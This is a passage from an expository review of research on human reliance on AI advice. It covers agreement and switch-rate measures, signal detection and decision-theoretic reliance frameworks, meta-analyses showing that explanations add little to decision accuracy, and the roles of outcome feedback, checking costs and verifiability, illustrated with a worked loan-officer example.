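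Schemmer and colleagues' own results show that a single ratio is easy to misread. Without explanations, participants switched to right advice in 30% of the relevant cases. They kept right answers against wrong advice in 72%, so they switched to the wrong advice in the other 28%. They therefore switched almost equally often whether the advice was right or wrong, which suggests that they tended to keep their first answers regardless of the advice. The researchers, however, interpreted the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

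With explanations, people switched to right advice in 39% of cases and to wrong advice in 31%. The increase in switching to right advice was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the increase in switching to wrong advice was not significant. Advice with explanations raised people's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over their first answers, while advice alone lowered it by 1.6 points. This is modest evidence that the highlights helped people tell good advice from bad, but neither group did significantly better with the AI than without it.

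### Why more agreement is not better discrimination

The loan officer in the example switched to the software's answer in 60% of cases when it was right (15 of 25) and in 60% when it was wrong (6 of 10). When she and the software disagreed, she could not tell which of them was right. The table compares her with two other officers who gave the same first answers.

| | Officer in the example | Accepts everything | Switches selectively |
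|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 15 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Agreement rate | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 75% | 77% |

The selective officer agrees with the software exactly as often as the first officer does but makes eight fewer mistakes. The officer who accepts every recommendation is also more accurate than the first, even though she has stopped thinking about the applications. Higher accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that an officer is using better judgement.

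Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, separates the two. Here the signal is a wrong recommendation. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that a person rejects, and F the share of right recommendations that she rejects. Her ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. In the 35 disagreements, the first officer rejects 40% of the wrong recommendations and 40% of the right ones, so d′ is 0. The selective officer rejects 80% and 24%, which gives about 1.5. Someone who becomes more willing to accept recommendations in general will reject fewer of both kinds, and her d′ can stay the same while her agreement rate rises.

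Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, calculated what this does to accuracy. Suppose the AI is right in a share p of two-choice cases, and a person accepts a share A of its recommendations without being able to tell right from wrong. Her expected accuracy is

A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × A

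A person's accuracy is the share of decisions in which she accepts a right recommendation plus the share in which she rejects a wrong one. If the AI is right 75% of the time, every 10 extra points of agreement add 5 points of accuracy, whatever is on the screen. If it is right half the time, extra agreement adds nothing. Schemmer and colleagues' result is more interesting because their AI was right 50% of the time, so agreement alone could not have improved accuracy.

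Very low agreement limits a person's accuracy, even if she judges perfectly which recommendations to accept. Schoeffer and colleagues show that she cannot match the AI's accuracy, p, if the share of recommendations she accepts, A, is below 2p − 1. If the AI is 90% accurate, she can outperform it only if she accepts more than 80% of its recommendations.

### An experiment on used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the right answers. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, using the photographs, the technical specifications, and then both together. Some participants saw only the AI's answer based on both, while others saw all three answers. Half of each group also got written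 explanations. The researchers chose the listings so that the answer based on both was right 75% of the time.

In one study, "appropriate reliance" means the share of final decisions that were correct. It rose from 61.8% when people saw only the combined answer to 66.9% when they saw all three answers and their explanations.

| | Combined answer only | Three answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
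| Accepted right recommendations | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong recommendations | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Accepted recommendations overall | 64.9% | 74.1% |
| Right final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People shown the full display accepted more recommendations, both correct and incorrect. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, 9.2 extra points of agreement with a 75% accurate AI would raise accuracy by 4.6 points without any improvement in judgement, and the actual rise was 5.1 points. The figures in the table give a d′ of 0.31 with the simple display and 0.38 with the full one, a difference far too small for an experiment of this size to distinguish from chance. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation.

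In every 100 decisions, the fuller display led people to accept about 7 more correct recommendations but catch 2 fewer wrong ones. The simple display was better if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

Showing the separate answers had an effect only when the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. Mishra and colleagues interpret this as people treating agreement as proof. However, they had made the AI equally accurate whether or not its two partial answers agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the AI was right. This design isolates the persuasive effect of agreement well. Outside the laboratory, two assessments from different evidence are often more reliable when they agree, so the participants' reaction was understandable. Because disagreement did not make errors more likely in this experiment, it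 cannot show whether seeing a disagreement would help people catch errors in a system where it does.

The participants also didn't answer before seeing the AI's advice, so nobody can calculate the two reliance ratios or say how well they would have done without the AI.

### Relying too much or failing to tell the difference

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the usual definitions of reliance. When a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, she appears to have relied on it too little. Yet most of her mistakes often come from accepting wrong recommendations, which looks like over-reliance.

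Their solution is to define reliance as a rate: the probability that the person follows the AI when its answer differs from hers. This is the switch rate. They then compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, draws the right conclusions from it and chooses between the two answers in each case. The comparison uses four scores:

- the baseline, which is the better of always following the AI and always following the person's first answers
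- the benchmark, which is the ideal decision-maker's score
- the restricted benchmark, which is the ideal decision-maker's score if she must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did
- the person's actual score.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the restricted benchmark, which is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the restricted benchmark and the actual score, which is the performance lost by following the AI in the wrong cases.

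For the loan officer, the baseline is 75 and the actual score is 69. The benchmark depends on what she could have learned from the files. Suppose first that careful reading would have settled every disagreement. An ideal officer would then be right in all 85 cases in which either the loan officer or the software was right. If the ideal officer had to follow the software in exactly 21 of the 35 disagreements, she would choose 21 of the 25 in which it was right and score 81. The reliance loss is therefore 4 cases (85 − 81), and the discrimination loss is 12 (81 − 69).

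Now suppose the files contained nothing to help her decide between her answer and the software's. The software was right in 25 of the 35 disagreements, so the ideal officer would always follow it and score 75. If she followed it in only 21 of them, her expected score would be 69. The whole loss of 6 cases would be reliance loss, because her only mistake was following the software too rarely.

In both versions she under-relied by this definition, although she accepted 21 of the software's 25 errors. In the first version, the bank should help her read the files, but in the second it should tell her how accurate the software is or let the software decide.

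Applying the framework to real experiments sometimes changes how their results are interpreted. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI. The original researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In an earlier study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. That experiment therefore had little chance of showing that people and AI together do better than the AI alone.

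Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's prediction along with the case. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first relied on the AI at a rate closer to the ideal but had slightly higher discrimination loss.

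The framework's weak point is its benchmark, because researchers rarely know how much an ideal reader could learn from a hotel review. Guo and colleagues' main calculation treats every case as knowable, which tends to exaggerate the possible improvement, but they reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with a more cautious method. The framework also covers only choices between two given answers, so it doesn't apply when an officer can estimate a risk of 60%.

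### Experiments with no way to find the right answer

Experiments often resemble the second version of the loan example, where the files are no help. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025), Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that researchers can attribute participants' mistakes to bias only if the experiment gave participants the information a rational person would need to find the best decision. They examined recent studies of AI-assisted decisions in which researchers claimed to have found biased behaviour, and most did not meet this condition.

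Schemmer and colleagues did not tell participants how often the AI was right, and gave them feedback only on the two practice reviews. Participants' first answers were right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If people can barely recognise a fake review, their acceptance of a wrong answer about one is weak evidence of whether they would check a recommendation when they had the ability to do so.

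At work, people can usually find out more before they decide. A loan officer, for example, can phone the applicant's employer or ask for another bank statement, and has to decide whether the call is worth ten minutes. An experiment that gives participants only a short text and two buttons leaves out this decision. It may measure how people guess when they are unsure, but it is weak evidence that they are too lazy or too trusting to check.

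### Questionnaires and proxy tasks

Asking people whether they rely on an AI is much easier than watching them use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who described themselves as more reliant on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Self-reported reliance was even more weakly correlated with how often people used the AI's explanations (0.26). Such a questionnaire is useful for learning how people feel about a system, but it is a poor substitute for counting how often they follow its advice.

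Another shortcut is the proxy task, in which participants look at an explanation and predict what the AI will answer, instead of making a decision with its help. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested both shortcuts in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). Results on the proxy task did not predict results on real decisions, and people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed.

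In the loan example, an officer might learn that the software rejects anyone with high debts and two late payments. She could then predict its recommendations perfectly without knowing which of these applicants would repay. Predicting the recommendations is a fair test of whether she understands the software, and a developer looking for bugs may need exactly that, but the bank needs to know whether she notices when the software is wrong.

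### Does a long series of cases make people careless?

Participants in these experiments often judge 20 to 50 cases in a row. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues at LMU Munich and the research institute fortiss asked whether boredom causes some of the over-reliance that researchers attribute to AI. They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, with recommendations from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Every block of five biographies contained one wrong recommendation, so the researchers could track how over-reliance changed from block to block. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while the others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart, using links sent to their phones.

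Over-reliance generally rose during the series, by about 1.5 percentage points per block, and people spent less and less time on each biography. Both trends are consistent with boredom, but short sessions, which should have helped if boredom were the cause, didn't clearly do so. In the block-by-block analysis, people with short sessions were on average more over-reliant than those with a single long one, while a comparison of participants' overall rates found no significant difference. Over-reliance fell slightly in only one group, which had short sessions and no explanations.

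Zhang and colleagues call the cause unclear. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short ones may have been just as tiresome. People may also come to trust an AI over time however the cases are spaced, which would be a problem at work as well as in the laboratory. The experiment had 47 people in four groups, too few to settle the question. It shows that an over-reliance rate averaged over 50 cases can hide a trend, and that researchers should report when in the series the errors occurred. A long, dull series of cases is also fairly realistic for some jobs, such as reviewing loan files.

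### How far researchers agree on the measures

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for experiments published since 2018 and found 22 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, using three approaches. Ten studies counted every accepted wrong recommendation as over-reliance and every rejected right one as under-reliance. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' ratios or similar measures. The other two used a "dominance" approach, comparing first and final answers in all eight combinations of right and wrong to determine whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. This approach includes cases where the person initially agreed with the AI, which the ratios leave out.

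| Measure | Studies that used it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate | 8 |
| Accuracy in cases of initial disagreement | 5 |

More studies measured over-reliance than under-reliance, which could make readers think that people's main fault is accepting too much advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, however, people rejected correct advice in most of the cases where they needed it.

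Twenty of the 22 studies asked participants for a first answer at least once, so this design is standard in research, though it is probably uncommon in real software. Twenty studies used people without relevant expertise, mostly crowd-workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Because the reviewers excluded experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, these 22 are among the more careful studies in the field. The wider literature probably measures reliance less precisely, and most pooled estimates of the effects of explanations come from it.

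Nearly all these measures also depend on each case having one right answer and on a person either accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that these conditions often don't hold for generative AI. If an AI drafts a letter to the rejected applicant and the officer keeps two paragraphs, corrects a figure and deletes the rest, she has relied on some of the draft, but none of the ratios can measure whether she relied on the right parts.

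## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Most experiments on explanations use the simplest measure of success, the share of final decisions that are right. By that measure, people in early experiments who saw an AI's recommendation with an explanation usually did better than people who worked alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight of these results with the AI's own performance. In all eight, the AI alone did better than the people using it.

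| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI and its explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, one study | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Fake hotel reviews, another study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Nutrition prediction | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Income prediction | 65% | 75% | 73% |

When an AI is right 87% of the time, anything that makes people accept more of its answers will raise their accuracy. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, a 10-point rise in agreement with the AI adds 7.4 points of accuracy, even if people cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Experiments with such an AI can show that explanations persuade people, but to find out whether explanations help people notice errors, researchers had to look separately at the cases the AI got wrong or choose tasks on which people were about as good as the AI.

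### Apartment prices and a transparent model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that looked at the errors, with 3,800 people in total. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand so that they could not pick the most flattering result afterwards. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear regression. This kind of model starts from a base price and adds a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some people saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two facts about the apartment or eight. All four versions predicted the same price for each apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the display.

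This design also removes the problem of fidelity, because the numbers on the screen were the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each, and then saw twelve more. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

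People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, so the display helped them understand it. But they followed it no more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped because the model was more accurate than they were. On the two odd apartments, people who could see the model's workings corrected its mistakes less than people who could not.

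The researchers had not expected this, and used the other three experiments to find out why. Scaling the prices down to the American median did not change the result. When participants gave their own estimate before seeing the model, those with the transparent version corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a note that the apartment had a strange layout, and for them the disadvantage of the transparent version almost disappeared.

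Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload made people studying a column of numbers overlook the odd apartment. This explanation fits the results of all four experiments. It also fits the finding that people who saw the workings of the eight-fact model did worst on several measures, although the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data. The note is weaker evidence for overload than it seems, since it would help anyone who had missed the layout, whatever the reason. Participants in the first experiment also got $2.50 however well they did, so they had little reason to study each apartment carefully.

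### Confidence scores compared with explanations

People might not need to understand a model if they knew how likely each of its recommendations was to be right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 crowd-workers. Each worker predicted whether each of 40 people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age and occupation. For each person, the workers gave their own answer, saw information from the model, made a final choice and then learned the right answer. Each right decision earned them 5 cents and each wrong one lost them 2 cents. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five levels of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual. The model was right on 75% of the cases, and people alone were right on 65%.

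Half the participants saw the model's confidence, given as the number of times out of ten it was right about similar people. They switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Participants who didn't see its confidence switched about equally often at every confidence level. This difference appeared even among people who had to hand the decision to the model without seeing its answer.

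People learned from the confidence figures when to rely on the model, but their decisions did not become more accurate. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. They rarely disagreed with the model anyway when its confidence was high, and their own answers were no better than the model's when its confidence was low. Knowing when to doubt the software helps an officer only if she has a better basis for deciding. Some participants were told the person's marital status, which their version of the model lacked, but this added little information, since that version was still 83% accurate in ordinary testing, compared with 84% for the full model.

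In a second experiment, nine new participants saw SHAP bars instead of confidence figures. They switched about as often when the model was unsure as when it was sure, just like people who saw only its answer. The bars had been expected to look evenly balanced in uncertain cases and so make people more cautious. Nine people are far too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the effect of confidence figures was clear against a comparison group of the same size.

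### An experiment with people and AI of equal skill

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations under fairer conditions. They recruited 1,626 crowd-workers, and about 100 in each group passed the screening and finished. Participants either judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions, close to people's accuracy when working alone in a pilot. Participants saw the AI's recommendation together with each case and learned the right answer afterward. For the reviews, they earned 5 cents for each right answer and at least 50 cents extra if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

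Everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence, and some groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations were either LIME highlights or phrases picked by one of the researchers. For the test questions, they were short written arguments. One version explained only the recommended answer. Another also explained the AI's second choice, and a third included that second explanation only when the AI's confidence was low.

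On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw the AI's answers and confidence 89%. This is called synergy, when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, and it also appeared on the other two tasks. No kind of explanation did significantly better than confidence alone on any task. On beer reviews, accuracy was 88% when people also saw LIME highlights for the recommended answer. The hand-picked phrases were no better than LIME's, so the lack of improvement was probably not due to poor computer-generated explanations.

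Explanations had two opposite effects, which roughly cancelled out in the average. On beer reviews and test questions, people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, because the explanation made them more likely to accept the answer in both cases. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the results from the test questions.

For book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by 5% on the AI's errors. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could spot these errors themselves and may have learned early to ignore the AI. One participant stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers. The contrast is a reason for caution, because each set of reviews contained only eight AI errors and the test seven. A hundred people judged each error, so the results are fairly solid for those 23 cases, but other errors might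 produce a different pattern.

Arguments for both answers made people agree less with the AI when it was unsure, as intended, but this was not enough to raise accuracy. The reason may be that the AI was right on 18 of 25 reviews even in the half where it was less confident, so a reader who became more sceptical in general would reject more good advice than bad.

People still liked some of these displays better. When judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked, confidence-dependent explanations found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Some said that highlights helped them read faster, which may be a benefit, although a reader who skims the highlighted opening of a review can easily miss its negative ending.

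### What the pooled experiments show

Experiments on different tasks use different scales, so a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, first converts them to a common unit. The usual one is the standardised difference

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

where M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group differ from one another. On beer reviews, the explanation group averaged 88% and the confidence group 89%, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points. The standardised difference is therefore about −1/5.5, or −0.18. Had individuals varied twice as much, the same one-point gap would have counted as −0.09. Meta-analysts mostly report Hedges' *g*, which is the same quantity with a small correction for studies with few participants.

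*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study measured how often people chose the right answer from a fixed set.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice and no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained and unexplained AI advice, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
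| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 means about five more correct decisions in every 100, and 0.09 means about one. Most of the benefit of explained advice therefore comes from the advice rather than the explanations. A study that compares people given explained advice only with people working alone will find an effect close to the larger one, and readers may credit it to the explanations. This weakness is common, and Haag had to exclude 82 otherwise relevant reports because they had no suitable comparison group.

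Even the gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for faults that can bias a result, such as unclear random assignment to groups or dropping participants after the fact. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits. In the 17 studies at low risk, the difference was 0.05 and not statistically significant. The interval includes gains of up to 0.14, so explanations may help a little on average, but a large average benefit is hard to reconcile with these data.

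The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimated effects were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The three may still differ in how well they work, because the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, which includes both moderate harm and moderate benefit.

Apart from a few exceptions, the studies seem to agree that explanations have only a small effect on accuracy. About half of the variation between studies was more than chance would produce, but when Haag removed the five most extreme results, that share fell to 15% and the average effect hardly changed, to 0.10. Haag himself takes the variation as a sign that explanations work in some settings and not in others. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer and colleagues, 2022), which pooled fewer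 studies, found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions.

### Explanations and trust

Many developers add explanations to win people's trust, but the effect on trust also looks modest. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared). The correlation is weak by the paper's own scale, although the abstract calls it moderate.

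It is also unclear exactly what went into this number. Atf and Lewis describe 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust through interviews and observation, although their selection rules excluded qualitative work. A correlation with trust is also desirable only if people trust the systems that deserve it, and the figure doesn't measure whether they do. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that AI advice made participants slightly more confident in their own decisions, but found no evidence that explanations increased their confidence further.

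### People and AI compared with the better of the two

Haag's analysis does not settle whether a bank should have an officer review the recommendations at all. That depends on how the officer and the software together compare with the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, and took 370 effect sizes from them. Each effect size is a standardised difference, and an experiment with several groups or measures yields more than one.

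On average, people with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference to this second result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give these features less attention. They compared experiments that differ in many other ways, so Haag's comparison of explained and unexplained advice, which agrees with their finding, is the better test of explanations.

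The result did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. A study that used the same interface on several tasks illustrates this.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
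| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If they are right, much of the disappointing evidence on explanations comes from tasks on which participants could not have judged the AI's advice well, whatever the display showed them. The hypothesis also relates to Bainbridge's irony, because organisations usually install software where it outperforms their staff, who would then be less able to judge when to overrule it.

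Synergy also varied by task: it was negative (−0.27) when people chose among fixed options and positive (0.19) when they created something, such as a text or an image. The positive estimate came from only 34 effect sizes, and the true value could be zero. The search for experiments ended in June 2023, before most of the research on chatbots.

Even if adding a person lowers accuracy on average, the officer may still be worth keeping if they catch the worst mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in fields such as radiology or bail, a few rare errors can do more harm than many ordinary ones. In most of the pooled experiments, every error counted the same, so the average doesn't show whether people prevent the most harmful ones.

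### Does feedback on outcomes change the result?

Most of these experiments gave no outcome feedback, meaning that participants were not told the right answer after they decided. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this design puts explanations at a disadvantage. A loan officer who sees the software cite a short credit history as a reason against a loan, and then learns that the applicant repaid, can begin to work out when that reason is a bad one. Without the outcome, she can judge only whether the reason sounds sensible.

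They went back to the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and recorded which experiments gave feedback.

| Experiments with explanations | Effect sizes | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The gap between the two is large, and Berger and colleagues estimate a 97% probability that feedback was associated with higher synergy. In experiments without explanations, they found no clear difference between those with feedback and those without. This fits their idea that people need feedback to learn how useful an explanation is. In three datasets that recorded every decision, they also found that participants increasingly sided with the better-performing AI when they had useful information to learn from. Most papers report only an average over the whole session, which would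 hide such learning.

But none of the 74 papers compared the same task with and without feedback. The evidence is a correlation across experiments, so those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways that helped. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this. They repeated the analysis twelve times, each time controlling for one other characteristic of the experiments, and the result did not change direction. With 24 effect sizes, controlling for several characteristics at once would be difficult.

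Participants got feedback in only ten of the papers, and Berger and colleagues list just four of those as including explanations. One of the four is Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which produced synergy. But the researchers had deliberately matched the AI's accuracy to that of people, which makes synergy easier to achieve, and the synergy was just as large without explanations. The positive estimate of 0.30 measures how far people with explained advice surpassed the better of person and AI, not how much the explanations added, and people might have done so with unexplained advice too. Zhang and colleagues also gave feedback after every case, and neither confidence figures nor SHAP bars made their participants more accurate.

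The estimate for explanations without feedback is clearly negative. It is the more certain of the two estimates, and it may apply to many workplaces. All 370 effect sizes come from laboratory or online experiments, where researchers can reveal the correct answer within seconds. Berger and colleagues add that feedback helps people learn when it is accurate and prompt, and that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning. A loan officer, for example, may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Her bank could let her practise on old applications with known outcomes, but these would all be loans it had approved, so she would learn nothing about the applicants it always turns down.

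## Why do people accept wrong recommendations that come with explanations?

In several of the experiments so far, explanations made people more willing to accept a recommendation but no better at noticing a wrong one. Researchers have proposed at least five reasons. People may find checking too much effort or be unable to check. They may take the explanation as a sign that the system is competent, feel that the system is responsible for the decision, or mistake the system's agreement with them for independent confirmation. The remedy depends on the reason, since a quicker explanation would help an officer who is short of time but not one who thinks the decision is no longer hers.

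### The cost of checking

Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation may have judged, without thinking much about it, that checking wasn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a choice of this kind. They describe their framework in words, but a simplified rule gives the main idea. A person checks a recommendation when

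p × d × V > c

where p is the chance, as she sees it, that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, V is the value to her of correcting it and c is the effort of checking. The rule leaves out the option of doing the whole task alone and the risk that a check makes her reject a right answer.

Suppose the loan officer expects one recommendation in ten to be wrong (p = 0.1), and rereading the file would reveal an error half the time (d = 0.5). Correcting an error is worth 10 to her (V = 10), and she puts the effort of rereading at 1 (c = 1). The expected gain from checking is 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than the effort, so checking isn't worthwhile. If an explanation points her to the entries that matter, d might rise to 0.9 and c fall to 0.4. The expected gain is then 0.9, and checking becomes worthwhile. But if the software improves until she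 expects only one error in fifty, the gain falls to 0.18 and she stops checking again. The applicant would probably set V much higher than the officer does.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their framework in five experiments, in which 731 people looked for the way out of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in a pilot. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

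The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Without highlights, people accepted more wrong answers in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Highlights made no clear difference in the small or medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted a benefit in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, where finding the path without help takes longest, highlights reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy.

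Another 170 people got the path in words ("left, left, up, right") beside the maze. In both medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw highlights. The words described the same kind of path as the highlights, so the most likely reason for the difference is that the written directions were more tedious to follow.

The researchers varied V by paying 114 people 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid 50 cents. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports that small payments also made people more cautious in 2026 experiments by Valerio Capraro and his co-authors, but did not remove the effect of wrong advice.

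A framework like this can explain almost any failed experiment afterwards. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations didn't help in Bansal and colleagues' study because the reviews were too easy and the explanations of the law school questions were too complicated. Their fifth experiment partly addresses this problem by separately measuring how much people valued each explanation. Seventy-six people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlights in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. People therefore valued explanations most where, according to the framework, they save the most effort.

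In an exploratory test, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people reject errors they can see at a glance. In practice, a program that can detect an illegal step could look for another path instead.

### Explanations that settle the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. A path through a maze is an unusual explanation because anyone can follow it to the end and see whether it is right. Fok and Weld compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions take very long to find but little time to check.

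The same type of display can let a person verify an answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader still has to read the rest of the review, which ends by calling the film terrible.

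Even a very inaccurate AI can improve a person's accuracy if its explanations let her verify its answers. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person working alone classifies 80% of images correctly. The AI is right on only 10%, but its explanations always let her tell when it is right. She accepts those answers and classifies the other images herself, so her expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

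Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In all five results where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well with only recommendations and confidence scores. The split is clean, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so knowing which explanations worked could have influenced which ones they called verifiable.

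Feature attributions rarely let people verify an answer, because an AI can reach a wrong answer for a plausible reason, as with the film review, or a correct answer for a bad reason. If the officer notices a bad reason behind a correct answer, she may reject the answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to work through the file herself. On this view, fidelity also matters less than much of the research on explanations assumes. For a single decision, a justification that the software never used is good enough if it lets the officer confirm the answer, though fidelity still matters to a developer looking for faults.

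A loan officer can use an explanation to verify that an applicant made three late payments, or to notice that the software relied on something absurd, but no explanation can confirm that the applicant will default. Two applicants with identical files may get the same recommendation, and one may repay while the other defaults. Fok and Weld therefore think it unfair to call reliance inappropriate whenever the advice turns out wrong. They would ask whether the officer followed the judgment more likely to be right, her own or the software's.

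### Easy and hard biographies

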